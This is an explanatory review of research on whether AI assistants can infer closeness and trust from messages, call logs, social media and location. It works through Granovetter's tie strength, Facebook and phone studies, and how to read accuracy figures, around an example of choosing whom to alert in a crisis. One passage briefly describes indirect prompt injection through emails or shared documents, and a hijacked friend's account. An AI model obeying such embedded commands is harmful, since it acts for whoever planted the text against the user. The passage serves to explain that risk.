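# How reliably AI assistants can infer whom a person trusts from personal data

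## Closeness, trust and the choices an assistant makes about people

AI assistants increasingly work from their users' private records, such as messages, emails, call logs, photographs and calendars. Software can estimate from these records which contacts are close to a user, and an assistant that also acts for her may use the estimate to choose whom to notify, what to share and whose requests to follow. Most research predicts closeness, and only a few studies predict trust. Siri AI, which Apple (2026) announced in June, searches a user's messages, emails and photos, takes actions across apps, and can draft a message in the tone and punctuation the user normally uses with that recipient. Klosowski (2026) reported its arrival in September in *How to Limit What Apple’s New Siri AI Can Access*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. He judged it far more powerful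 than the old Siri but said it required deeper access to the phone.

Suppose an assistant can read a woman's messages, and late one evening they suggest that she is in danger. She does not respond when it asks if she is all right. Someone should be told, and the assistant has to choose whom. She writes most often to her manager. Her brother adores her but repeats everything he hears to their parents. Her oldest friend lives two streets away, and they speak about four times a year, always by phone. Until the spring she exchanged dozens of messages a day with a man she has since left, and he may be the danger. Ranking her contacts by the number of messages over the year would put her manager and her former partner at the top.

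OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that avoids guessing whom a user trusts by having the user name one adult in advance. That adult has a week to accept, and trained reviewers look at the situation before any alert goes out. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), which estimated that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT, noted that setting up the feature may be difficult for a person already in crisis. The woman in the example has named nobody, so any name the assistant suggests is an inference.

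### Tie strength and closeness

Sociologists call the strength of a relationship tie strength. The usual definition comes from *The Strength of Weak Ties* (Granovetter, 1973), which describes it as a "probably linear" (that is, weighted-sum) combination of four things: the time two people spend on each other, the emotional intensity between them, their intimacy (mutual confiding) and the services they do for each other. Granovetter left the weights to later empirical work. He expected the four components to mostly rise and fall together while staying somewhat independent. An assistant has difficulty when they diverge, as with a manager who scores high on time and low on confiding.

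He also assumed, in a footnote, that ties are positive and symmetric, because negative or one-sided ties would have complicated an exploratory paper. That was reasonable for an essay on how information and influence spread, but it is less reasonable for inferring whom a person trusts. The relationship with the former partner involved long hours and great intensity, and nothing in the four-part sum identifies it as a threat.

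Granovetter's main hypothesis explains why mutual friends count as evidence of a strong tie. He argued that the stronger the tie between two people, the larger the share of their combined acquaintances who know them both. Part of the reason is time. If Ann spends 60% of her time with Bea and 40% with Carl, and the two arrangements are independent, all three will be together 24% of the time, so Bea and Carl will probably get to know each other. Friends also tend to resemble one another, so Bea and Carl are likely to get on, and each would feel some strain if they disliked a good friend of Ann's. But mutual friends are a sign of a strong tie, not part of its definition. The networks textbook chapter *Tie Strength* describes a common mistake of confusing tie strength with properties that merely accompany it, such as similarity.

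Closeness is narrower than tie strength and means how emotionally near one person feels to another. Researchers normally measure it by asking people. Computing research often treats the two as the same. Gilbert (2012), in *Predicting Tie Strength in a New Medium*, describes tie strength as a general sense of closeness. Gilbert also gives the standard warning against inferring closeness from the volume of contact, because people write to some colleagues "intensely, but not deeply" and stay close to childhood friends they have lost touch with.

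### Trust in a particular matter

Trust is one person's willingness to rely on another in a particular matter where the other's failure would hurt. This wording follows *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone's actions, in the expectation that this person will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control them. Most trust is limited to particular matters, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* expresses with a formula from the political theorist Russell Hardin, "A trusts B to do X". The encyclopedia also distinguishes trust from mere reliance, since a person whose alarm clock fails is disappointed but not betrayed.

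Computer scientists have adopted the same structure. In *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?*, a pilot study of language models, Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2025) break trust into a truster, a trustee, an action and a goal. They include safety, the belief that the other person poses no harm, among the beliefs that make up trust. A system that scores contacts without specifying an action omits the X in Hardin's formula, so its scores look much more like measures of closeness.

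Mayer and colleagues trace one person's trust in another to three perceived qualities. Ability is skill within a specific domain. Benevolence is wanting to do the truster good, aside from any profit in it. Integrity is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable. A truster's general readiness to trust people also matters, especially before she knows anything about the other person. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a potential mentor at work. A mentor who is knowledgeable and honest but has no attachment to the junior employee may use the employee's confession of mistakes to benefit the company at the employee's expense. A kind mentor who doesn't know what to tell whom in the firm may accidentally damage the employee's career.

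In personal life, a person can just as easily have one of these qualities without the others. The woman trusts her doctor with a diagnosis but would never think of inviting her to a birthday party. Her brother is undoubtedly benevolent, but he cannot keep a secret, which Mayer and colleagues would count against his integrity because they treat discretion as part of it. A dear friend may be the best person to cry with but impossible to reach at midnight because he turns his phone off at ten.

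Mayer and colleagues built their model for workplaces and cautioned that trust in dating and similar relationships may have a different basis. Colquitt, Scott and LePine (2007) later tested the model in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity*, pooling 132 independent samples, but they too studied leaders, coworkers and job performance. The three grounds of trust are therefore a sensible checklist for friends and family, but this evidence can't settle how much each one matters between sisters.

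Closeness and trust overlap. In *Predicting Tie Strength With Social Media*, Gilbert and Karahalios (2009) had 35 Facebook users rate 2,184 friendships on five questions. Users' answers about how they would feel asking the friend for a loan of $100 or more correlated 0.69 with their ratings of the relationship's overall strength. Their answers about how helpful the friend would be in a job search correlated only 0.45. Squaring these correlations gives the shared variation, about 48% for the loan and 20% for the job. The loan and job answers correlated just 0.40 with each other. Neither question measures trust directly, and the participants all came from around a single university. Still, the figures fit Hardin's formula, in that whom a person would ask depends quite a lot on what she is asking for.

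### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is the user's attitude towards a contact, while trustworthiness is whether the contact would in fact act well if relied on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person can have good evidence for trusting someone who does not deserve it. For example, a user may trust a flatmate who secretly reads her post, and an assistant that predicted her trust perfectly could then alert that flatmate when she needed help. Checking predictions against the user's own ratings can show whether the system has identified the people she trusts, but not whether they would help her.

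Colquitt and colleagues found support for treating trust and trustworthiness as separate concepts. In their data, trustworthiness helped predict risk taking and job performance even after they controlled for trust. They also describe ability as the "can-do" part of trustworthiness and character as the "will-do" part. This distinction is useful for the evening in question, because the woman needs someone who is both able and willing to come.

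People can also behave as if they trust someone when they don't. Mayer and colleagues give the example of an employee who cooperates with a colleague he distrusts, because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming him. This looks like trust, and personal data contain only the behavior, not the reason for it. A woman may share her location with her husband because she trusts him or because he insists on it, and the log entry is the same in both cases.

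### From trace to action

A trace is any record that a relationship leaves in personal data. Metadata show who communicated with whom, when and for how long, but not what they said, which is the message content. Contact lists and social networks show mutual friends, and co-location means that two phones were in the same place at the same time. Gilbert and Karahalios counted the days since two people last communicated, the words they had exchanged on public profile pages, their friends in common and the photographs in which both appeared. To gauge intimacy, they searched the text for 1,635 word stems in categories such as family, health and money.

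Software turns these traces into numbers, which a model uses to score each contact. Researchers usually fit or check the model against users' own ratings of their relationships, which serve as the ground truth. A rule then converts the scores into action, for example by alerting the highest-scoring contact or sharing a location with everyone above a cut-off. Any of these steps can go wrong. The oldest friend's phone calls leave nothing in the messages, so she may drop out before the model scores anyone. Or the model may get the brother's closeness right, and the rule may then send him something confidential.

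After modelling tie strength, Gilbert and Karahalios suggested privacy controls that would guess which friends are "trusted and untrusted" and require a stronger tie for more sensitive material, such as photos. Their own correlations show why this inference from tie strength to trust, though easy to make, needs care.

Social delegation means letting an assistant decide, on the user's behalf, whom to contact, inform, give access to or take instructions from. Much of it is harmless. If Siri drafts an email to the user's manager that is too informal, the user can fix it before sending it. Delegation becomes a safety issue when choosing the wrong person can do real harm and the user cannot easily undo the choice.

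In the crisis alerts described above, the wrong recipient may ignore the alert for hours or may be the source of the danger. OpenAI limits part of the damage by keeping its notifications brief, giving the general reason for concern but no chat transcripts.

Disclosure of health or location information is harder still to reverse, because nobody can unlearn a diagnosis or the address of a refuge. Account access is only partly reversible. The user can change a password in a minute, but she cannot retrieve photographs that someone has copied, and she may not recover stolen money.

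The remaining type is accepting instructions, where the assistant does what a contact's message asks. Sullivan (2026) explains in *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* that text from an email or shared document can reach the model in the same stream as the user's own requests and may work as a command, which researchers call indirect prompt injection. A rule of obeying only trusted contacts would be no more reliable than the estimate of who they are, and even with a correct estimate it would fail if a stranger took control of a friend's account.

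### Counting the errors

Suppose the woman has 100 contacts and would ask 15 of them for serious help. These numbers are illustrative. By her own account, she trusts those 15 people in one broad matter. They need not be her closest contacts, and some might let her down. The base rate, or the share of all her contacts she actually trusts, is 15%.

Accuracy is the share of contacts that a system classifies correctly. A system that picks nobody is right about 85 of the 100, so it scores 85% and is useless. Now take a system that picks 20 contacts, 10 of them correctly:

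| | She would ask them | She would not |
|---|---|---|
| System picks them | 10 | 10 |
| System passes them over | 5 | 75 |

Its accuracy is also 85%, since it classifies 10 trusted contacts and 75 others correctly. Precision and recall show the difference. Precision is the share of the system's picks who are trusted, here 10 out of 20, or 50%. Recall is the share of trusted contacts whom the system picks, here 10 out of 15, or 67%. The 10 wrong picks are false positives, and the 5 missed contacts are false negatives. For account access, false positives are the main worry because each one gives access to someone who isn't trusted. In a crisis, the 5 missed contacts may not matter much as long as the alert reaches one of the other 10.

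An accuracy figure therefore means little without the base rate. Gilbert estimated that a rule that labels a tie strong when two people message each other at least N times would be 61% accurate at best, against a baseline of 52%. For the woman with 100 contacts, a rule with 61% accuracy would be far less accurate than picking nobody.

Precision also falls when trusted contacts are rarer, even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model picks 80% of trusted contacts and wrongly picks 20% of the others. On a test set with 50 of each, it makes 40 right picks and 10 wrong ones, for a precision of 80%. Among the woman's contacts, it picks 12 of the 15 she trusts and 17 of the other 85, so precision drops to 41%.

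Many studies report AUC, which needs no cut-off because it measures only how well a model orders people. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen trusted contact scores above a randomly chosen untrusted one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The woman's contacts form 15 × 85 = 1,275 such pairs, and a model with an AUC of 0.80 puts 1,020 of them in the right order. AUC does not depend on the base rate, which makes it convenient for comparing studies. But it averages over the whole list, while a crisis alert may depend only on the top name. If a model ranks the former partner first, then all 15 trusted contacts, then the other 84 untrusted ones, only 15 pairs are in the wrong order. The alert then goes to the former partner even though the AUC is 1,260 ÷ 1,275, or 0.99.

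## Estimating closeness from social media activity

The usual method of estimating closeness from social media comes from a 2009 study by Gilbert and Karahalios, who looked for the weighted sum of activity traces that best matched users' own ratings of their Facebook friends. Later researchers tried the method on other users and on Twitter, and their results vary a good deal.

The 35 participants, mostly students and staff at the University of Illinois, each spent half an hour in the laboratory. A browser script opened the profile pages of randomly selected friends and added five questions to each page, which participants answered by dragging a slider. They rated 62 friends on average. Three of the questions covered overall strength, the loan and the job search. The other two asked how upset the participant would be if the friend "unfriended" them, and how important it would be to bring the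 friend along to a rival site. The ratings run from 0 to 1.

Meanwhile, the script collected the 74 variables that the researchers had chosen as possible predictors and sorted into seven dimensions. Intensity, intimacy, duration and reciprocal services roughly match Granovetter's four components. Later sociologists had proposed the other three: the structure of the surrounding network, emotional support, and social distance (gaps in education or politics, for example). Some variables are quite crude. The researchers measured reciprocal services only by links posted and Facebook applications in common, and emotional support only by gift icons and counts of words such as "congrats" and "hate".

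### How the model turns traces into a score

The model is mostly a weighted sum. For friend i it reads

sᵢ = α + βRᵢ + γDᵢ + N(i) + εᵢ

where sᵢ is the strength of the tie, α is a constant and εᵢ is the error. Rᵢ holds 67 individual variables, each with its own weight in β. Dᵢ holds products of pairs of variables, which allow one trace to change the meaning of another, so that intimate words can count for more or less depending on who the mutual friends are. Gilbert and Karahalios limited these products to 13 variables with few missing values, because using every pair would have given the model more terms than there were friendships. N(i) describes the strength of the participant's ties to the friends whom they share with friend i, through seven summary figures such as the mean, the variance and the maximum.

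That last term makes the estimates circular. If Bea and Carl know each other, the estimate for Bea depends partly on the estimate for Carl, which depends partly on the estimate for Bea. The researchers dealt with this by fitting the model repeatedly. They first set every strength to zero, so that mutual friends contributed nothing, and applied least squares, which picks the weights that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between predictions and ratings. They then calculated N(i) from the resulting provisional strengths, fitted the model again, and repeated these two steps until the results barely changed, which took nine rounds. Because of this term, a contact's score rises when the mutual friends have high scores, regardless of how the contact and the user have interacted.

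For overall strength, the adjusted R² was 0.534, so the model explained about 53% of the variation in ratings after a penalty for its many terms. Its average error was 0.099 on a scale from 0 to 1. The intimacy variables carried the most weight, about a third of the total. Days since the last communication and days since the first had the two largest individual weights, largely because the researchers assigned extreme values to friends with whom a participant had never communicated on Facebook. In effect, any communication at all raised a friend's score a great deal.

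The model fitted the answers about asking for a $100 loan roughly as well as it fitted those about overall strength, and better than it fitted the other three questions. The loan question is the closest this study comes to measuring trust. But the loan and strength answers had a correlation of 0.69, so a model of closeness would fit the loan answers fairly well even if none of the traces related specifically to trust. Gilbert and Karahalios did not report whether the loan model identified anyone the strength model missed.

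### What 87% accuracy means here

The model distinguished strong ties from weak ones with 87.2% accuracy. The researchers counted a prediction as correct if the prediction and the participant's rating were both above their respective means or both below them.

Dividing the friendships at the mean produces two nearly equal groups, so 87% accuracy is a large improvement on Gilbert's 52% baseline. But "strong" then means only above average for a Facebook friend. For the woman with 100 contacts, a perfect classifier of this kind would label about 50 as strong. Even if those included all 15 people she trusts, its precision in identifying them would be only 30%.

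The researchers also scored the model on the friendships they had used to fit it. They argued that cross-validation, which holds back part of the data for testing, was unnecessary because the model was highly constrained and they had not tuned the cut-off. This is only partly convincing, because the model has roughly 150 weights and least squares will fit some of them to chance patterns in the data. With 2,184 friendships, this probably inflates the score only modestly, at least for these participants. A more serious concern is that the same 35 people supplied every rating, whereas an assistant has to make predictions for new users. A fair test would leave out whole participants and predict their friendships from everyone else's.

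### The friendships the model got wrong

An average error of a tenth leaves room for some very large misses. Gilbert and Karahalios held ten follow-up interviews about the friendships with the biggest gaps between rating and prediction, and they describe five of these friendships in detail:

| Friend | Participant's rating | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Close friend from high school who uses phone, email and instant messages | 0.96 | 0.47 |
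| Professor with whom the participant had taught | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| Former neighbor who writes from her small son's account | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Former partner, out of touch for about six years | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Near-stranger with a few dozen mutual friends | 0 | 0.44 |

The high-school friend is the clearest case of the model having the wrong records. The participant said "We trust each other," but the two rarely used Facebook to talk. The neighbor did use it, but through an account in a three-year-old's name. Better weights would not have helped much in either case.

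The near-stranger had communicated with the participant just twice. His score came from belonging to a group of relatively strong friends. It was slightly higher than the professor's, so any cut-off low enough to include her would also have included him. The gap in education and the direction of the wall posts (messages on a user's public profile page) lowered the professor's score. The participant had rated her highly partly by comparison with other professional contacts, remarking that the professor still remembered the participant's name.

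The case of the former partner shows that even a user's own rating can include what the user wishes were true. The two had been best friends for seven years before they dated, and the participant admitted that the rating of 0.6 expressed a hope of regaining some of that friendship. For an assistant deciding whom to call tonight, 0.11 may well be the better number.

The researchers chose these cases because they were the worst, so the interviews can't show how common each kind of error is.

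### Moving the model to other users

In 2012 Gilbert reported on We Meddle, a website that applied the Facebook weights to Twitter. He used substitutes for Facebook measures that Twitter lacked, such as the difference in follower counts for the difference in education. Among the accounts a user followed, the site put those scoring more than half a standard deviation above the mean in an Inner Circle list and those more than half a standard deviation below it in an Outer Circle list. Users could remove people from these lists but could not add anyone. The site was tried by 2,114 people from 52 countries.

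To estimate the error rate, Gilbert used the 236 people who had made at least one correction and saved at least one list. They removed 1,105 of the 14,075 accounts on their lists, or 7.85%. He doubled this to 15.7% to allow for people whom the lists had wrongly left out, and concluded that the model largely carried over from Facebook, where its error had been 12–13%. He called 15.7% an upper bound, but it is one only if users noticed and removed every mistake. The estimate also leaves out the hardest cases, those in the middle band, where users had nothing to correct. Almost half of the 27,529 relationships that We Meddle had scored for these users fell in that band. However, excluding everyone who corrected nothing probably raised the estimate, because some of those people must have been satisfied with their lists.

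People wrongly placed in the Inner Circle came disproportionately from large clusters of accounts that followed one another, much like the near-stranger on Facebook. One user's Inner Circle was full of former colleagues, and a few other users wrote in, mildly annoyed, to ask why theirs included an ex-partner.

Pereira's 2012 master's thesis, *A Feasibility Study for Modelling Tie Strength with the Facebook API*, applied seven of the 2009 weights to 1,341 friendships of a new group of Facebook users, most of them Portuguese. The scores correlated only 0.31 with the users' ratings, explaining about 10% of the variation. In a pilot with 200 friendships, the correlation was 0.27, both for overall strength and for the loan question. This was a reduced version of the model, without the products or the mutual friends. But Pereira also fitted a new model with 13 variables to the new ratings, and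 it explained just 16% of the variation in the data used to fit it, so unsuitable weights were only part of the problem. The data were also less complete. Gilbert and Karahalios had read whatever the participant's browser displayed, whereas Pereira had to rely on Facebook's API, the official channel through which outside programs request data, and about a fifth of the participants refused access to their private messages.

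*Predicting Tie Strength with the Facebook API* (Spiliotopoulos, Pereira and Oakley, 2014) used 18 variables on 1,728 friendships to separate strong ties from weak ones with 65.9% accuracy, and very strong ties from all others with 86.3% accuracy. The higher figure may not reflect better prediction. In Pereira's similar sample, 17% of friendships were rated above 0.6 and 10% above 0.7, so a rule that classified no friendship as very strong would have been right about 83% of the time with a cutoff of 0.6, and 90% with a cutoff of 0.7.

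The largest direct follow-up, *Key variables to predict tie strength on social network sites* (Luarn and Chiu, 2015), studied 6,477 friendships of 145 undergraduates. It reports an "accuracy" of just over 50%, which seems to be its adjusted R² of 0.52 for overall tie strength. The paper reports no test of sorting friends into strong and weak, so the 50% probably doesn't mean that the model did no better than chance. If the figure is the adjusted R², the model fitted about as well as the one from 2009. It did somewhat worse on the loan question, at 0.46.

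Even so, the result makes the method look better than it is, because Luarn and Chiu first excluded two groups of people. They removed relatives, on the grounds that family ties stay stable with little contact, and friends whom the participant rated as close but seldom contacted through Facebook. These exclusions were reasonable for a study of how Facebook activity reflects friendship, but an assistant may need to find exactly these people, such as a sister or a friend who always phones.

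The predictors' weights did not carry over to the new group of users. Time since first and last contact, prominent predictors in 2009, had no significant relation to overall tie strength, and neither did education. Being tagged together at the same place and commenting on wall posts were among the best predictors. A "like" on a photo predicted less closeness after the model accounted for the other variables. A model of this kind can therefore fit a new group of users about as well as the old one, but only after it is refitted to ratings from the new users.

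### Counting what people send each other

Jones, Settle and colleagues (2013), in *Inferring Tie Strength from Online Directed Behavior*, tested whether Facebook activity can identify a user's closest friends. They recruited Facebook users through advertisements and asked them to name their closest friends in real life. For each of 789 users, they paired the first friend named with a random other Facebook friend, then counted the comments, messages, wall posts, photo tags and other interactions the user had directed at each over six months. The closest friends had received an average of 37.5 comments, compared with two for the others.

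Jones and colleagues' model gave the probability that a given pair were closest friends. With cross-validation, which the 2009 study had skipped, it was 84% accurate with an AUC of 0.92. Adding up all the interactions did nearly as well, at 82% and 0.90. A model using only private messages was 75% accurate, about the same as one using only public wall posts (76%). They concluded that an application could recognize close friends without opening anyone's private messages.

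This result can be consistent with Gilbert's warning that message counts barely beat the baseline, because the tasks differ. Gilbert divided friends at the middle of the range, where differences in closeness are small. Jones and colleagues compared the closest friends with a random draw from the rest, and most people exchange few messages with a random Facebook friend.

The model's precision also depends on the even split of the test pairs. The model recognized 582 of the 789 closest friends, or 74%, and wrongly picked 47 of the 789 others, or 6%, so its precision on the test pairs was 93%. At the same rates, for a user with 200 friends, only one of whom is the closest, the model would find that friend about three times in four and would also pick about 12 other people. Some of the 12 would presumably be good friends too, since the comparison group included everyone but the first person named.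 The results are useful as a shortlist to show the user but not good enough for choosing one person to receive an alert.

The researchers also discarded 736 responses because the name given did not match any of the user's Facebook friends. Some names were misspelled, and some closest friends had no account. The researchers had no reason to think that this skewed the results. But the method can never find a closest friend who isn't on Facebook, and the 84% doesn't account for such people.

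### Finding a partner from the shape of the network

In *Romantic Partnerships and the Dispersion of Social Ties*, Backstrom and Kleinberg (2013) hid the partners' identities for about 1.3 million Facebook users who had declared a spouse or partner, then checked how often a measure ranked the right person first. The ground truth was a declared relationship, so the study measured neither closeness nor trust, though partners are usually among a person's strongest ties.

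Guessing that a user's partner is the person with whom they share the most mutual friends was right only 24.7% of the time, although Granovetter's reasoning suggests it should be a good guess. It often fails because workplaces and colleges form dense clusters in which everybody shares dozens of friends with everybody else, close or not. Partners stand out because they have met people from separate parts of the user's life.

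Backstrom and Kleinberg measured this with what they called dispersion, which counts the pairs of mutual friends of the user and a candidate who do not know each other and have no other friend in common within the user's network. The count is divided by the number of mutual friends so that a candidate does not score high just for sharing many friends with the user. For example, a woman and her husband might have ten mutual friends: four of her colleagues, three of her relatives and three old classmates. If the members of each group know one another but nobody in the other groups, there are 4 × 3 + 4 × 3 + 3 × 3 = 33 unconnected pairs, so he scores 33 / 10 = 3.3. A colleague who shares 20 office friends with her, all of whom know one another, scores zero.

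This simple version identified the partner 48.0% of the time. A refined version, with extra weight on mutual friends who connect separate groups, reached 50.6% overall and 60.7% for married users. Random guessing would be right at most 2% of the time. When the researchers combined 120 features, including messages, photographs and profile views, the top-ranked friend out of several hundred was the partner in 70.5% of cases.

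Many of the wrong answers were relatives. Among married users, the refined measure ranked either the spouse or a family member first about 76% of the time. For some purposes, identifying a brother or sister would be just as useful as identifying the spouse.

Two further results matter more for safety. First, the method assumes the user has a partner. When Backstrom and Kleinberg tried to predict whether users were single, network features raised accuracy only from 59.8% to 61.6%, because single people also have friends who span their social circles. Second, the pattern takes time to form. In relationships less than a year old, counting how often the user had viewed someone's profile worked better than dispersion, while dispersion worked better in older relationships. The study did not follow the pattern after a separation, but couples do not lose all their mutual friends as soon as they separate,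 so a partner the user has left could easily still rank first months later.

### Later work and changing platforms

Dhakal (2017), in *Predicting Friendship Strength in Facebook*, added the language of comments to the usual activity counts, including their sentiment and whether friends agreed or contradicted each other. On 680 friendships from 34 users, the model was about 85% accurate at telling close friends from acquaintances, which is easier than also classifying the friendships in between. Dhakal defined close friends partly as people "whom you trust in real life", so the labels mix trust with closeness, and it is unclear which of the two the model inferred.

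In 2012, Gilbert remarked that Facebook had changed, perhaps substantially, since he and Karahalios collected their data in 2008, when the site did not yet allow comments on status updates. By the time of Dhakal's thesis, users could also react to a post with a heart or an angry face. Each such change alters what a count of interactions means. The finding that public posts reveal as much about closeness as private messages dates from the second half of 2010, and it depends on friends still writing to each other in public. If they have moved to private chats, an application that leaves those chats unread to protect privacy may have little to count.

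Access to data limits the results as much as design does. Backstrom and Kleinberg could use Facebook's internal records of who had viewed whose profile. Luarn and Chiu could retrieve only wall posts from the last 90 days and message threads active in that period. A friend who writes four times a year might send one message or none in 90 days, so a model would treat her much like someone the user has forgotten.

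## Estimating closeness from calls, messages and location

Call logs, text logs and location history are mostly metadata. They cover many relationships that leave little trace on Facebook, such as those with friends who always phone.

Much of the optimism about such records goes back to Eagle, Pentland and Lazer (2009), who gave phones to 94 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. For nine months the phones logged calls and used Bluetooth to detect which other participants were nearby. The researchers compared these logs with the participants' own reports of who their friends were, and concluded that they could infer 95% of friendships from the phone data alone. However, they were predicting whether people described each other as friends, which people can do without being close, let alone trusting each other.

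### Phones in the same place

Malik, Doryab and colleagues (2020), in *Can Smartphone Co-locations Detect Friendship?*, point to two problems with the earlier model. Eagle and his coauthors did not cross-validate it, and they used all nine months of data to model friendships that participants had reported in the first month. An assistant would have only the data it had collected so far. The percentage of friendships a model finds also leaves out false positives. Ninety-four people form 4,371 pairs, and if 4,000 of those pairs were not friends (an illustrative number), wrongly flagging 5% of them would add 200 false friendships.

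Adams objected in 2010 that people have "close strangers and distant friends", and that a method based on proximity gets both wrong. The woman in the earlier example may spend forty hours a week a few meters from her manager. As Malik and colleagues summarize the exchange, Eagle and his coauthors replied that some social processes may affect people without their noticing, and that sensors might detect these. That is a fair reason to measure proximity in research on how habits spread, for instance, but it doesn't much help an assistant that needs to know whom the user herself considers close. Proximity is useful in a different way on the evening in question, because it can show which friends are near enough to come over.

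For their own study, Malik and colleagues recruited members of an American undergraduate fraternity and analyzed nine weeks of data from 48 of them. In up to three surveys, each man identified which other members were his friends, which were close friends, and whom he went to for advice. The researchers used the phones' locations and the Wi-Fi hotspots they detected to calculate 2,513 features for each pair, such as their median distance apart at weekends or the longest time they spent within 422 meters of each other at night. When the researchers averaged distances over the whole period, roughly as Eagle and his coauthors had done, mutual friends stood out clearly from everyone else. But this pattern did not help classify individual pairs, because the averages hid how much behavior varied from week to week.

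The model's performance depended on how the researchers split the data into training and test sets. If they split it at random, Dan's answer about Eli could land in the training set and Eli's answer about Dan in the test set, even though the location records behind both answers are identical. Splitting by pair of people keeps both answers in the same set. Splitting by time, with the first four weeks for training and the later ones for testing, comes closest to an assistant's situation.

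| How they divided the data | Precision | Recall | Correlation with the men's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 69% | 21% | 0.30 |
| By pair | 65% | 17% | 0.26 |
| By time | 68% | 11% | 0.21 |

The last column is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for random predictions and 1 for perfect ones. Accuracy stayed at 79–80%, but always answering "not friends" would have been right 77–78% of the time. With the data divided by time, the model found only about one friendship in nine. A reduced set of 19 features, chosen from the early weeks, raised that to 23% but lowered precision to 58%. The same men appear in training and testing under all three methods, so none of these figures measures how well the model would work for a new user.

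The answers about close friends overlapped strongly with the answers about advice, so they are the study's nearest measure of trust. The model had to predict whether a man who had named another as a friend had also called the friendship close. With the data divided by time, it was 57% accurate, compared with 52% for always giving the more common answer, and it identified one in five close friendships.

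About 13% of ties formed or dissolved between surveys, but when the model was trained on the earlier period and tested on the later one, it predicted no change for any pair. An assistant with the same weakness would keep treating a former partner as a current one.

The kind of data Eagle and his coauthors used is now hard for an ordinary app to collect. Malik and colleagues could not use their own Bluetooth records, because Android and iOS had stopped giving developers the permanent addresses of nearby devices. An assistant on one person's phone also lacks the location of any contact who has not chosen to share it.

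### Counting calls and texts

Call logs can be collected from a single phone, and in one small study they tracked closeness well. *Beyond Dunbar circles* (Tamarit, Sánchez and Cuesta, 2022) reanalyzes that study's data. The original researchers gave phones with 500 free minutes a month and unlimited texts to 24 school-leavers aged 17 to 19 and followed them for 18 months, during which 18 started university. The researchers compared the logs with three questionnaires and concluded that the number of calls was a reliable estimate of emotional closeness. The free minutes may have helped by giving participants a reason to make most of their calls on the logged phone.

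The way people divide their social time is also a more general reason to expect counts to work. Tamarit and colleagues cite research in which people give about 40% of their social time to their closest 5 or so contacts, 20% to the next 10, and 40% to everyone else in a network of about 150. That comes to 8% for each of the closest five, 2% for each of the next ten and 0.3% for each of the rest. Differences that large should show up in almost any record of contact. But these figures are averages, and they cover all social time, much of which people spend together without using their phones.

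The students' closest contacts changed considerably over the 18 months, although the fraction of calls that went to whoever ranked first, second and so on stayed stable. A total over the whole period can therefore mix two different sets of close people. This is why the woman's former partner ranks near the top of a list based on the year's messages.

*You Never Call, You Never Write* (Wiese, Min and colleagues, 2015) compared the call and text logs of 36 people with their own accounts of their relationships. Frequent or long calls and texts usually indicated a strong tie. But using the logs to separate strong ties from weak ones produced many errors, mainly because little contact did not reliably mean a weak tie. Some participants also communicated a lot with people they did not consider close.

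A year earlier, a technical report by the same group had put the accuracy of inferences from call and text logs at about 91%. Both findings can be right if strong ties were a small share of the contact lists, because a model could then miss many of them and still have high overall accuracy.

*Evolving the Ecosystem of Personal Behavioral Data* (Wiese, Das and colleagues, 2017) describes follow-up interviews with participants. Some said they saw the person face to face all the time, as with their own child. Others still felt close to someone who had moved away, although they now spoke less. Some felt obliged to be close to a parent or grandparent with whom they rarely communicated. Others mainly used a channel the study did not log, such as Skype.

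More data would solve only part of this. Access to Skype would have revealed the Skype conversations, and location records might have picked up the child at home. But the log is already correct about the friend who moved away: contact has dropped, even though the two are still close. Ratings given out of obligation may not measure trust, since a grandson who rates his grandmother as close out of duty may not think of her as someone to call in trouble.

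These findings suggest that an assistant should treat heavy contact as moderately good evidence of closeness and a lack of contact as missing information. Gilbert and Karahalios did nearly the opposite in their Facebook study by assigning extreme values to friends who had never communicated, which made a lack of contact strong evidence against closeness.

The logs also need more preparation than is apparent from the results. Many contacts had several entries in the phone, so Wiese and colleagues merged these by hand. They also removed businesses. In a separate study of contact lists, they found names such as "Mom" and "Nancy, Bill's friend". If software doesn't match "Mom" to an email address under her full name, it splits her calls and messages between two entries and may rank both too low.

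### Instant messages and the kappa statistic

*Analyzing the Influence of Instant Messaging on User Relationship Estimation* (Dwarakanath, Charrier and colleagues, 2016) added WhatsApp and Threema messages to call and text logs. Twelve people at a German university installed the study's app for a month. Two barely used it and two left every rating slider at its default, which left eight participants, with 249 rated contacts and 7,191 calls and messages. WhatsApp and Threema offered no official way to read a user's history, so the app copied incoming messages from the phone's notifications and missed the user's replies.

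The result they put first is 77% accuracy with a kappa of 0.33. Kappa measures how much better a model does than chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the model's accuracy and pₑ is the accuracy expected by chance, from a guesser who uses each label as often as the model does but assigns the labels at random. A kappa of 0 means no better than that guesser, and 1 means perfect. Turning the formula around gives the chance level behind the result:

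pₑ = (pₒ − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.77 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.66

Random guessing would have reached about 66% accuracy. The model gained 11 of the remaining 34 percentage points, which gives a kappa of about one third.

The 77% does not refer to closeness. It is the average of four separate tests of whether a contact was a friend, a relative, someone from work or someone from a hobby. Because few contacts belonged to some of these groups, always answering "no" does remarkably well. The last column below follows from the makeup of all 249 contacts:

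| Is this contact from the group? | Model's accuracy | Kappa | Accuracy of always answering "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends | 61% | 0.23 | 52% |
| Family | 81% | 0.38 | 86% |
| Work | 91% | 0.28 | 93% |
| Hobby | 76% | 0.44 | 71% |
| Average | 77% | 0.33 | 76% |

The highest accuracy in the table, 91% for work contacts, is lower than the accuracy from labeling no one a work contact. The kappas are still above zero because the model correctly identified some colleagues and relatives, which always answering "no" would not do.

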